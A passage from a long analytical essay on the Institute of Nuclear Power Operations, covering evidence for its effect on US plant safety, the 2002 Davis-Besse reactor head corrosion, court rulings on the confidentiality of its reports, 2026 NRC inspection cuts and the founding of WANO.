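Selling the plants could have made them more dangerous if the new owners cut corners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used the same kind of comparison and concluded that safety had improved at the plants that were sold. Hausman's article about the study reports fewer unplanned shutdowns and other sudden power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure for workers. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

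Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they saw as problems with its methods and data. They found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment in reply. Benson's separate analysis found about a sixth fewer event reports at plants that had been sold, but it was not designed to show cause and effect. The most cautious reading is that the sales did not make plants noticeably less safe and may have made them somewhat safer.

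That result may depend on the NRC. Hausman attributes it to owners avoiding safety problems that could lead to a long and expensive shutdown. This explanation works only if a regulator is willing to order one. Hausman also warns that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. An NRC study of earlier deregulation in American aviation and railways and in British nuclear power found some harm to safety in all three industries, but concluded that deregulation could be compatible with a reasonable safety record.

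The sales also show that a utility has its own reasons to prevent scrams. Place, the INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple one costs about $10 million. A well-run company would try to avoid that expense without INPO, but it is unclear whether it would have known how.

### What INPO can take credit for

None of these studies isolates INPO's effect. The closest in subject is Khan (1998), *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Khan built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry and linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. According to Camacho, the results showed that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

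A simulation like this is useful for working out how INPO might help. If reports from one plant prevent failures at another, for instance, the second plant's staff have more time for maintenance, which prevents further failures. But the size of the simulated benefit depends on how much the modeller assumes utilities learn from INPO, so we can't use the simulation to determine what would have happened at real plants without INPO.

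A better test may be possible with INPO's own records, which include decades of ratings and the dates of its visits to each plant. Researchers could check whether plants improved faster after a visit than similar plants that were waiting for theirs, or compare plants that only just received a poor rating with those that only just avoided one. Neither test would measure the effect of belonging to INPO, but they would show whether its inspections and ratings made a difference. The ratings are private, so outsiders cannot run either test.

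For now, the case for INPO depends on whether plants improved in the areas where its work should have helped. The strongest evidence concerns operator error, since people's training and conduct were INPO's main concern from the start. David and colleagues' figures imply that operator error caused about 49 outages a year at the 47 plants they studied before 1980 and about 10 a year between 1986 and 1991, a fall of almost 80 per cent. Outages from equipment failure fell by about 65 per cent.

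Training had expanded in between. American utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and training staff grew eightfold in a decade while the number of plants grew by two-thirds. The NRC had also tightened its requirements for operators, so it deserves some of the credit. But since the training programmes had to go through INPO's accreditation system, it is hard to believe that INPO contributed little.

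The same study supports INPO's basic idea that management matters. At ten of the 11 sites with more than one reactor in the sample, the reactors did not differ significantly in either their level of risk or how it changed. Similar reactors under different management could have very different levels of risk. Before the accident, Brunswick 2 in North Carolina had about four times the risk of Cooper in Nebraska, although General Electric had supplied both reactors and they were about the same size and age. Differences in the rest of the plant may explain some of this gap. But if good management explains much of it, an organisation that shows weak managers what strong ones do could reduce risk substantially.

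INPO probably deserves credit for a substantial part of the improvement in training and everyday operation, especially in the 1980s, and for helping to spread good practice since then. Any percentage put on its share would be a guess, because the NRC made many of the same demands and could enforce them, and from the late 1990s profit gave the plants' new owners another reason to improve.

INPO's contribution to preventing rare disasters is much less certain. Blandford and May found that after accidents, the industry more often adopted lessons that also made plants more efficient, such as better operating procedures. It was slower to spend money on protection against unlikely events such as severe floods. INPO has been most persuasive about lessons that improve efficiency, because a utility that follows its advice can expect to generate more electricity and spend less on repairs within a few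 years.

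## Davis-Besse, 2002: a danger INPO failed to catch

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. About six and a half inches of solid steel should have held it in place, but the workers found that the steel beside the tube was gone. In 1977, the plant had nearly had the accident that later happened at Three Mile Island, and INPO had been inspecting it for about 20 years.

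The lid, or vessel head, is a dome of carbon steel bolted to the top of the reactor. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the hole had a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of the steel. Only a stainless steel lining remained, which Nuclear Engineering International says was 6.35 millimetres (a quarter of an inch) thick and the campaign group NIRS says was three-sixteenths of an inch. The lining was there to prevent corrosion and was not designed to hold back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch.

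If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the top of the reactor. The emergency pumps were meant to keep the fuel covered, but they might not have worked properly. Public Citizen's *NRC Issues Second-Most Severe Finding for Safety Violation to FirstEnergy* (2003) describes faults in the plant's emergency cooling system that would have made an accident worse.

Estimates differ on how close the lining came to bursting. According to The Electricity Forum's *Possible Ohio nuclear disaster could've been worst in U.S. history, paper reports*, the head might have been within two months of failure, but regulators thought the plant could have run safely for longer. The NRC's precursor analysts later estimated the chance of core damage during the plant's last year of operation, including the emergency cooling faults, at about 6 in 1,000, which is 6,000 times the level at which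 an event counts as a precursor. GAO (2004), the audit office of Congress, called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

### How acid ate through the lid

The cooling water in a pressurised water reactor contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the chain reaction. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles passed through the head of the reactor vessel, mostly for the control rods. They were made of a nickel alloy that can crack after years in hot water. When water leaks through a crack, it turns to steam and leaves the acid behind.

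Dry acid crystals do little harm to hot steel, but wet acid can be very corrosive. In tests that imitated a leaking nozzle, it ate through carbon steel at up to about four inches a year. At that rate, it could go through the head in:

6.63 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.7 years

This is less than the roughly 22 months between the plant's 2000 and 2002 refuelling outages, when workers could look at the head. The actual damage probably took longer. The NRC task force concluded that the hole began to form in the second half of the 1990s and grew over several years. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC inspectors found evidence of corrosion dating from 1998 or earlier.

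A leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly can do this. Davis-Besse's licence allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources. It allowed none through the metal of the reactor system itself, but enforcing that rule meant finding out where the water was coming from.

### The signs that staff explained away

Workers could see the head only by pushing a camera through small drainage holes around its edge. In 1990 staff proposed cutting larger openings, but managers cancelled the work in 1992. Staff proposed it again in 1994, and managers then postponed it at least 11 times.

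Videos from three refuelling outages show the deposits growing. In 1996 a light dusting of acid covered the head, with larger deposits around some nozzles. By 2000 the people filming described "mountains" of it, much of it red or brown, and the camera got stuck. Workers washed the head with hot water, but after the first day someone removed the equipment without consulting the engineer in charge. Workers put the head back on schedule, with acid still covering its centre. The plant's auditors then praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning it. The auditors had read a report on the cleaning but had not looked at the head or watched the videos.

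There were also signs elsewhere in the building. Unidentified leakage rose about tenfold in late 1998. Acid coated the containment's air coolers so often that workers cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. It also clogged the filters on the radiation monitors, which were partly meant to detect leaks. Staff normally changed these filters monthly, but at times had to change them daily.

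In May 1999 the filters began to turn reddish brown. A laboratory identified the material as iron oxide, or rust, and thought the particles had probably come from a very small steam leak. The company brought in large air filters to catch the rust and moved the monitors' sampling points. It also got the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown when the monitors failed.

Staff blamed the acid on leaking joints above the head and on a temporary change to some relief valve pipes. Both explanations were reasonable at first, but the acid and rust kept appearing after May 1999, when workers restored the pipes to normal and found no leaks at the joints.

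Staff at the plant had also seen what boric acid could do. In 1998 a leak at another valve dissolved all of one steel nut, 93 per cent of a second and 30 per cent of a third. A Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop in May 2001. One was that staff had failed to recognise red or brown deposits as a sign of serious corrosion. The last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" At the time of the workshop, red and brown deposits covered the plant's reactor head.

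In spring 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found cracks that ran around several of its nozzles and could eventually make one break off. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling outage in spring 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. Workers found the hole during the inspection that followed.

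### What INPO had seen

INPO's ratings of Davis-Besse in the years before 2002 are not public, nor are its evaluation reports from when the hole was growing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether INPO considered the plant excellent, average or poor.

One earlier INPO evaluation of Davis-Besse, from January 1993, became public after the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's and the NRC's assessments of 56 plants that year. The NRC reviewed the evaluation for a senator in 1994. INPO mentioned only strengths in its summary but made five criticisms in the rest of the report, covering teamwork in simulated emergencies, radiation measurements, late reports of equipment failures, and two aspects of training.

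None of the five concerned boric acid, although the plant was running with a known leak at the time. Workers had found the leak in March 1992, at a joint in a pipe from the vessel head, and managers had put off the repair for a year because they expected little corrosion. By the time workers repaired the joint in March 1993, the acid had eaten away more than an inch of metal.

Two of INPO's criticisms look more important in hindsight. The plant was slow to tell others about its equipment failures, and many of its radiation technicians did not know the lessons in an INPO report about accidents elsewhere. Similarly, the NRC's task force found in 2002 that staff were generally unaware that acid had caused much more corrosion than expected at two other American plants in 1987. INPO had noticed an early sign that Davis-Besse was bad at learning from others, but did not consider it serious enough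 for the summary.

There is less evidence about what INPO knew later. The task force reported that some outside reviewers had noted the plant's long history of leaks and the corroded valve but had not connected these signs. It did not name the reviewers, but INPO was probably among them because it regularly evaluated every plant.

INPO's public statements afterwards were brief. *Safety from the Operator's Perspective*, a set of slides by Ellis from his time as INPO's president, lists two responses to Davis-Besse. One was to deal with problems that weaken safety culture. The other was to "improve our ability to identify organizational factors that can cause performance to decline". The second is close to an admission that INPO's evaluations had not been good enough, but it does not show what the evaluators had seen or how they had rated the plant.

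The NRC also missed the danger, even though it had inspectors based at the site. Its staff considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), the agency still rated it among the top plants just after workers found the hole. In 2000 the senior inspector learned there was acid on the head, but he assumed the plant would deal with it and did not tell his supervisor. Managers at the regional office were concentrating on plants they considered weaker.

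### Why peer inspection missed it

The performance indicators were poorly suited to a fault like this. A small leak through the head does not cause a scram, reduce output or take an emergency pump out of service, so a plant could get full points on WANO's index while acid corroded its reactor head. Shutting down to look for the leak would have lowered its score. The NRC had an indicator for leakage, but its threshold for concern was half a gallon a minute. Davis-Besse's unidentified leakage was between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute for most of the last three years.

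Managers also had reasons not to look closely. In the slides *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, FirstEnergy's own investigators blamed a focus on production combined with doing the minimum that regulations required. The number of engineers fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. The engineer responsible for controlling acid corrosion also looked after several major cooling systems. Some staff told the NRC's task force that pressure to finish outages on time had contributed to leaving acid on the head.

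This part of the failure reflects worst on INPO. The NRC could at least say that the measured leakage was within the legal limit, but INPO's evaluators were supposed to notice when a company was doing only the minimum. Even without seeing the reactor head, an experienced maintenance manager from another plant could recognise staff cuts, postponed repairs and the same cleaning job done 28 times.

But visiting peers might also have accepted the plant's explanation, because much of the industry believed it. In 1993 the owners of reactors like Davis-Besse's told the NRC that a leaking nozzle would leave large deposits of acid, and that corrosion would take six years to weaken the head below the required margin. They expected routine inspections to find a leak long before then, and the NRC agreed. Cracked nozzles had first appeared in France in 1991, but many American engineers and regulators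 either did not know the details or thought foreign experience did not apply to them.

Davis-Besse's staff expected cracks to appear at other plants first because theirs was relatively new, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC replied that their real attitude was that it "can't happen". By the end of November 2001, every other Babcock & Wilcox plant had found cracks in its nozzles.

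INPO's methods also depend heavily on how well a plant examines itself. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that INPO emphasises self-assessment and programmes for correcting faults. This usually makes sense, since a plant's own staff see far more than a team that visits for two weeks. At Davis-Besse, though, the auditors praised work they had not seen, and managers believed their system for correcting faults was working well. Visitors who relied on these records would have been misled too.

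### Millstone

A few years earlier, inspectors had also been slow to deal with failings at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at its owner, Northeast Utilities, found that one reactor's crew routinely moved all of its hot fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis assumed it would normally move only about a third. Galatis got little response from managers and went to the NRC, some of whose staff already knew about the practice. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were shut, and the NRC did not let the first restart until 1998. INPO had been evaluating the plant throughout, but the public record does not show whether it noticed the problem or pressed the company to fix it. At Davis-Besse, someone also raised a concern about how thoroughly workers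 had cleaned the head in 2000, but the plant's ombudsman apparently never recorded it.

### What INPO changed

In November 2002 INPO sent every plant a report on Davis-Besse. It recommended that managers discuss the case, assess their own plant's safety culture, and list any abnormal conditions that nobody could explain. The last recommendation was the most practical, because it meant listing signs like rust on a filter even when the leak was within the legal limit and the plant was running well.

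In 2004 INPO published eight principles of safety culture. They include making everyone personally responsible for safety, encouraging people to question what they see, and treating nuclear technology as different from other technologies. INPO (2010) describes using the principles in evaluations, training, event analysis and visits to help plants.

Measuring whether a plant follows them is much harder. In 2003 the NRC's advisers on reactor safety spent a day discussing the subject. George Apostolakis, who chaired the discussion, began by admitting that he still didn't know what a good safety culture was, according to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 503rd Meeting* (2003). An NRC research director said the agency had stopped its research on how organisations affect safety, partly because the subject was so difficult. Ellis concluded that nobody could develop a comprehensive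 indicator of safety culture.

INPO therefore has to rely on its evaluators' judgement. That is probably better than relying on a survey score alone, but staff may tell evaluators what they want to hear. Operators at Peach Bottom had managed to hide even that they were sleeping on duty. INPO's current practice of giving strong plants less attention also carries a risk, since the NRC gave Davis-Besse too little attention because it considered the plant strong.

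Other changes dealt with the problem more directly. The NRC introduced new inspection rules for vessel heads, and many plants replaced theirs. FirstEnergy replaced the head at Davis-Besse, paid a fine of more than $5 million and kept the plant shut for about two years. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) also covers the cracks that workers found in the replacement head's nozzles in 2010, this time before the acid had done serious damage.

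### A failed model or a near miss

Defenders of INPO can argue that the wider system worked in the end, because the discovery at Oconee led to inspections at similar plants, and one of those inspections found the hole before anyone was hurt. Nuclear Engineering International reports that other plants had much better results when they checked their own reactor heads, so Davis-Besse was not typical of the industry.

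But INPO exists largely to find atypical plants, and it failed to find this one despite having years to do so. The discovery also owed little to peer pressure. FirstEnergy delayed the inspection until the NRC threatened to shut the plant, and workers noticed the hole only because a nozzle moved during a repair. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary, describes this as chance. Until then, the plant's safety had depended on a lining that was stronger than it had needed to be.

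The case for INPO is stronger after 2002, when it spread the lessons of Davis-Besse to every plant and began to look more directly at how organisations decline. But it is hard to separate the effects of INPO's work from those of the NRC's new rules and the new vessel heads.

How badly INPO failed depends partly on how it privately rated Davis-Besse. If INPO gave the plant a 1 or a 2 while the hole was growing, its evaluators misjudged the plant. If INPO gave it a poor rating and the company ignored the rating, the evaluators were right but INPO did not press the company hard enough, as at Peach Bottom. INPO could settle the question by publishing its evaluations of the plant from 1996 to 2001.

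## Confidential reports and reliance on the government regulator

INPO is a private body and does not have to publish its evaluations of Davis-Besse or any other plant. But the NRC's files contain many INPO documents, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies such as the NRC. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, the nuclear arm of the campaign group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for some of these documents. The dispute that followed lasted nine years and changed the law on what businesses can tell the government in confidence.

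### Critical Mass v. NRC

The group wanted INPO's reports on significant events at plants, not its evaluations or ratings. INPO based these reports partly on plant workers' candid comments. It sent them to its members and voluntarily gave them to the NRC, on condition that the agency not share them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the group's request under Exemption 4 of the Act, which covers confidential commercial information.

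The Act does not define "confidential". In a 1974 case about businesses in national parks, the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that information was confidential if its release was likely either to make it harder for the government to get such information in future or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The argument over INPO's reports was mainly about whether the NRC would lose useful information if they were released.

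The NRC conceded that it could legally force utilities to hand over the reports. A trial judge still ruled for the agency in 1986, reasoning that reports supplied under compulsion would be less candid. The appeals court sent the case back in 1987 because, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*, the judges wanted a detailed factual record of how disclosure would impair the NRC's access. The trial court ruled for the NRC again in 1990. In 1991 the appeals court sent the case back again, asking for "testimony from working-level employees" about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to speak to INPO.

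The court never got that testimony. The NRC and INPO asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, and in 1992 they won by seven votes to four. Judge James Buckley's opinion in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* kept the 1974 test for information that people must give the government but created a simpler one for information they volunteer. Under the new test, volunteered commercial information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release that kind of information to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the NRC could withhold them. Buckley called it "a matter of common sense" that people would stop cooperating if the government broke its promises.

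Critical Mass had warned that such a rule would let an agency and an industry hide information by arranging for companies to volunteer what the agency could have demanded. It alleged that the NRC had already done this by dropping plans for much wider compulsory reporting when INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The judges did not decide whether this was true. Buckley answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

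Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. She objected that a company could now make a category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable. One of her examples was animal tests and complaint surveys on silicone breast implants, which had been given voluntarily to the government's drug regulator. In 1990 a judge had applied the old test and ruled that the regulator could not withhold them. They reflected badly on the product, so a company would not normally release them.

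Ginsburg also thought that INPO's reports were close to the main purpose of the Act, because the public could compare them with the NRC's response and judge how well the agency was doing its job. The majority had a fair point that the old test was slow to apply, since the courts had spent years on one set of reports. But it relied on common sense to settle a factual question on which the same court had asked for evidence a year earlier.

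### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993 but considered the meaning of "confidential" 26 years later. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the government how much individual shops received in food stamps. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm because it found no such requirement in the Act's wording.

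The Court's 2019 ruling removed most of the difference between volunteered and compulsory information. After 1992, campaigners could still hope that the NRC would one day require utilities to submit INPO's reports, because the agency would then have had to meet the stricter 1974 test to withhold them. Under the 2019 ruling, the NRC could withhold even reports it had required, provided that INPO kept them private and the NRC promised to do the same. The Court left open whether information remains confidential without such a promise.

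Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, disagreed in part. Breyer wanted proof that disclosure would cause genuine harm to the owner's business, and argued that the public should not lose access "whenever government and business wish it so". INPO might have struggled to meet that standard, because it already sends its event reports to every American nuclear utility and a rival would learn nothing new from publication. INPO would have needed to show some other harm, such as lawsuits.

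The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) noted that the wider protection might make companies more willing to share information with the government. The NRC had used much the same argument to defend the secrecy of INPO's reports, and it deserves closer scrutiny than the courts gave it.

### Whether secrecy makes people frank

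Suppose a mechanic has fitted the wrong part and nobody has noticed. The mechanic is safer saying nothing if a report of the mistake could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Reporting it is less risky when only people who want to prevent a repeat will see the report, and other plants can then check their own parts before one fails.

Confidentiality also lets INPO's evaluators tell a chief executive about impressions they cannot yet prove, and it let Pate call Philadelphia Electric's head office "lethargic and defensive". If INPO published its evaluations, utilities would have more reason to contest them, and evaluators would probably write only what they could defend. Peach Bottom's managers disputed INPO's findings even in private.

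The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. No one at Peach Bottom told INPO that operators were sleeping on duty, even though its reports were confidential. Utilities also kept letting INPO in after Pate's letters about Peach Bottom became public in 1988 and an evaluation of Davis-Besse became public a few years later. These few releases are weak evidence of what routine publication would do, but they make it hard to believe that any disclosure at all would be fatal to INPO.

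The need for frankness is also a better reason to hide who spoke to INPO than to hide what INPO found. NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation removes names and other identifying details before putting the reports in a public database. Doing the same in nuclear power would be harder, because the country has only 95 reactors and a description of an event may well identify the plant, though not necessarily the worker.

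### What outsiders cannot check

The main argument against secrecy is that it keeps the public from judging either the plants or the inspector, as Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse showed.

Critics also object that the evidence of INPO's success comes largely from INPO. This is only partly right. The figures that show plants improving come mostly from compulsory reports to the NRC, but nobody can tell from them how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Most of the evidence that INPO's visits and ratings change what utilities do comes from INPO, its members and officials who work with it.

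Publishing evaluations after ten years would meet much of this criticism. Researchers could then use the ratings to test INPO's effect, which they can't do while the ratings are private. Most of the managers concerned would have moved on, so publication should do little to discourage frankness, although utilities might still worry about being sued. There are reasonable grounds for keeping new evaluations private, but they don't justify permanent secrecy.

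Because INPO's reports are confidential, the public depends on the NRC, which publishes its own inspection reports. While a reactor at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York was awaiting permission to restart, a local citizens' group, Retire Nine Mile One, complained in a letter to the NRC that "an industry group has become the industry watchdog", and that this removed the public scrutiny guaranteed by law. How serious the problem is depends on how much the NRC knows about INPO's work and how much it inspects for itself.

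### What the NRC may see

The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO sets out what each organization does. A newer version dates from September 2013, and officials were still holding yearly meetings under it in 2019, according to an NRC memorandum by Cowdrey (2019). The 2007 agreement is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it whenever its duties require.

INPO gives the NRC its finished event reports, and agency staff can read them on an internal network. INPO also supplies data on equipment failures and plant performance. The NRC must check a plant's figures with the plant before using them in a decision about it. It also cannot withhold a public warning solely because INPO has already covered the problem privately.

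The NRC has much less freedom with evaluation reports. INPO expects utilities to let NRC inspectors read them at the plant, and NRC managers can read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta, but the agency does not routinely receive copies. FOIA applies to records that an agency has obtained, so this arrangement probably protects the evaluations from a request like the one in 1984.

NRC staff may watch an INPO evaluation if the utility agrees, and the two organisations expected this to happen several times a year. Staff from an NRC regional office would not normally join a team in their own region. This separates the observer from the people who inspect the plant for the government, but the observer may then know little about the plant's history.

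The agreement also limits what the NRC does with INPO's findings. The agency steps in to get a problem corrected only if it is significant to safety and the NRC has "no other reasonable alternative". If a utility learns from an INPO evaluation that it has broken a rule, the NRC treats the violation as one the utility found itself.

Utilities must report serious hazards to the NRC themselves, and INPO prompts them to do so. INPO has told foreign governments that it makes sure the NRC hears about unreported breaches, but the 2007 agreement does not explicitly require it to. The nearest provisions are weaker, with INPO telling the NRC in regular calls which recent events it considers significant, and each side agreeing to lift restrictions on verified information that supports important safety conclusions.

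The NRC relies on INPO most directly for training. It accepts INPO's accreditation as meeting its training rule, though utilities may comply in another way. The agency observes at least one accreditation visit a year but cannot attend the accrediting board's private deliberations. It also examines new reactor operators itself, which gives it an independent check on their training, but it has no similar examination for maintenance workers. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak, to INPO" in this area. He was describing the two bodies as complementary, not criticizing the arrangement.

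### Fewer government inspections

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to inspect plants less. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the decision, together with changes from 2025 and others planned for security, cuts routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. A 2024 law and an executive order from President Trump had both directed the agency to become more efficient. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) described the cuts as part of a reorganisation that would also create an office for licensing advanced reactors.

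According to *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, the current inspection programme began in 2000 with about 2,165 hours a year at each site, peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, and had fallen to 2,012 hours before the vote. A 38 per cent cut from that level would leave about 1,250 hours.

Engineering inspections fell by much more than the average. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that NRC staff had proposed reducing them from 280 hours a year to 175. At the urging of the chairman, Ho Nieh, the commissioners decided that plants should have the 175-hour inspection only once every three years:

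175 ÷ 3 ≈ 58 hours a year

This is 79 per cent less than before. The staff had considered a yearly visit to be one of the main safeguards in their plan, and Crowell had opposed dropping it before the NRC had studied the effect of the other cuts.

The staff also wanted to abolish the team inspection that checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own faults. The commissioners kept it, but it will take place every three years, with two inspectors instead of four and a narrower scope. They also raised the threshold for recording minor problems, so some faults that inspectors notice will no longer count as findings in the NRC's public reports. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), by 2028 the plants will run the mock attacks that test their guards, while the NRC observes.

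Weaver makes the best case for the cuts in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, arguing that plants need less oversight because they perform better. Since 2000 they have had fewer scrams, accident precursors and serious inspection findings, while inspection hours have stayed roughly the same. But plants improved under the old level of inspection, so their record doesn't show how they will perform with much less.

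*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) adds that engineering inspections are useful even when they find nothing serious. They look for equipment that has not failed yet but might not work in an emergency, and recent ones found poor maintenance, inadequate tests and weak control of ageing parts. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, Nilsen quotes an unnamed NRC employee as saying that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident.

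Nieh has defended the plans by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That is probably true of what INPO examines, because its evaluators judge managers' leadership and criticise practices that are legal. It is less clearly true of the time they spend at plants. If a full evaluation every four years takes 20 evaluators ten eight-hour days, it averages 400 hours a year, about a third of what the NRC will still spend. INPO's smaller visits, training reviews and continuous monitoring narrow the gap.

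INPO also cannot easily replace engineering inspections, which the NRC is cutting most. These inspections look for hidden faults that may not affect a plant's output for years, while INPO is good at finding weaknesses in training and daily work, which tend to show up in a plant's performance. Crowell wrote that INPO's work should serve as a complement to the NRC's inspections and "not as a replacement".

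### INPO with a weaker backstop

A government backstop is a public regulator with the legal power to act when pressure from within an industry fails. If this backstop were weaker, INPO would keep much of its influence. The insurer NEIL would still read INPO's evaluations, chief executives would still see each other's ratings, and a simple scram (a rapid reactor shutdown) would still cost about $10 million. INPO would probably keep helping plants run reliably.

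The risk is greater with a utility that resists. Philadelphia Electric put off real change at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant, and FirstEnergy moved up its inspection at Davis-Besse only when the agency threatened an order. The NRC can still shut a plant or threaten an order. It also keeps two resident inspectors at each plant, and workers can still bring it complaints, as the General Electric engineers did at Peach Bottom.

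But a utility also has to believe that the NRC would use its power. Nilsen reports that the White House budget office can now review the agency's safety rules. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, said the country no longer had an independent regulator. She compared the situation to Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when officials had effectively let the plant's owner police itself. The comparison may prove too harsh. How the NRC treats the next badly run plant will be better evidence than either side's predictions.

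The NRC could also make INPO less useful by relying on it more. If the NRC started using INPO's evaluations in place of government inspections, a harsh evaluation could lead to penalties, and utilities would have more reason to hide problems from INPO. If the NRC cut its inspections but still did not act on most of the evaluations it read, nothing enforceable would replace those inspections.

The commissioners have put off this question. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the NRC will consider updating its agreement with INPO only after an assessment of the cuts due in December 2028. Marzano had asked for that review because the changes mean "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies". A September 2026 letter to Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), questioned whether the agency had properly evaluated the combined effect of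 its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

Crowell reminded the other commissioners that investigators of Three Mile Island had blamed the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and neglecting those already running. Herrera's memorandum describes the agency's "resource focus" as moving from oversight to licensing. The commissioners say they can increase inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. That would work for problems that cause scrams or equipment failures, but it could miss others. Davis-Besse still had one of the NRC's best ratings when workers found the hole in its reactor head.

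## Attempts to copy INPO in other countries and industries

INPO relies on a regulator that can close plants and an insurer that reads its evaluations, and the utilities that founded it hardly competed with one another. Attempts to copy it elsewhere usually lacked at least one of these advantages. Nuclear operators formed a worldwide version after the Chernobyl accident, and Japanese companies formed a national one after Fukushima. A presidential commission proposed a similar body for offshore oil after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful comparison because it also grew out of companies' fear of being blamed for each other's accidents, and economists have measured its results much more closely than INPO's.

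### WANO after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. Western utilities had no say in how Soviet plants were run, but an accident at one could turn voters and governments in their own countries against nuclear power. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) dates its founding to 15 May 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, nearly all of the 150 organisations that ran nuclear plants, from 31 countries, gathered in Moscow to sign the charter. Lord Marshall, who headed Britain's state electricity generator and became WANO's first chairman, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

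World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* notes that WANO took many of its programmes from INPO. Staff from other companies visit a plant and review how it works, and members send each other reports of events and good practices. INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta. The other original centres are in Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and a small office in London coordinates them.

Getting Soviet and Western operators to inspect one another was an achievement. Before Chernobyl, the nuclear world was split along Cold War lines, a WANO executive recalled in Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. The association's newsletter, WANO (2003), marked its 200th peer review, at the South Ukraine plant. But WANO took about 14 years to reach 200 reviews across more than 30 countries, while INPO completed 231 evaluations in one country in its first six and a half years. In the 1990s,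 therefore, foreign peers reviewed a typical plant outside the United States far less often than INPO evaluated an American one.

WANO also lacked most of INPO's means of pressure. No single insurer covers all its members, and no regulator has authority over them all. Two years before Fukushima, Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the NRC, wrote in *The global nuclear safety regime* (2009) that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a United Nations body, could inspect a plant's safety only if the country invited it, and could not even recommend sanctions for poor performance.

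Meserve wanted the agency to eventually be able to inspect plants when it chose, but he did not expect or particularly want a single world regulator. He argued that people who live near a plant need a regulator that answers to them, and that few governments would let outsiders decide whether their power stations could run. WANO's influence therefore depended on the regulator in each country. Where that regulator was weak, a company could accept a visit from WANO and ignore its advice.

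Peer pressure is also harder to apply on this scale. INPO has 22 members, whose chief executives meet regularly and depend on the same public and Congress. WANO has more than 125 members, which operate more than 460 reactors under dozens of governments.

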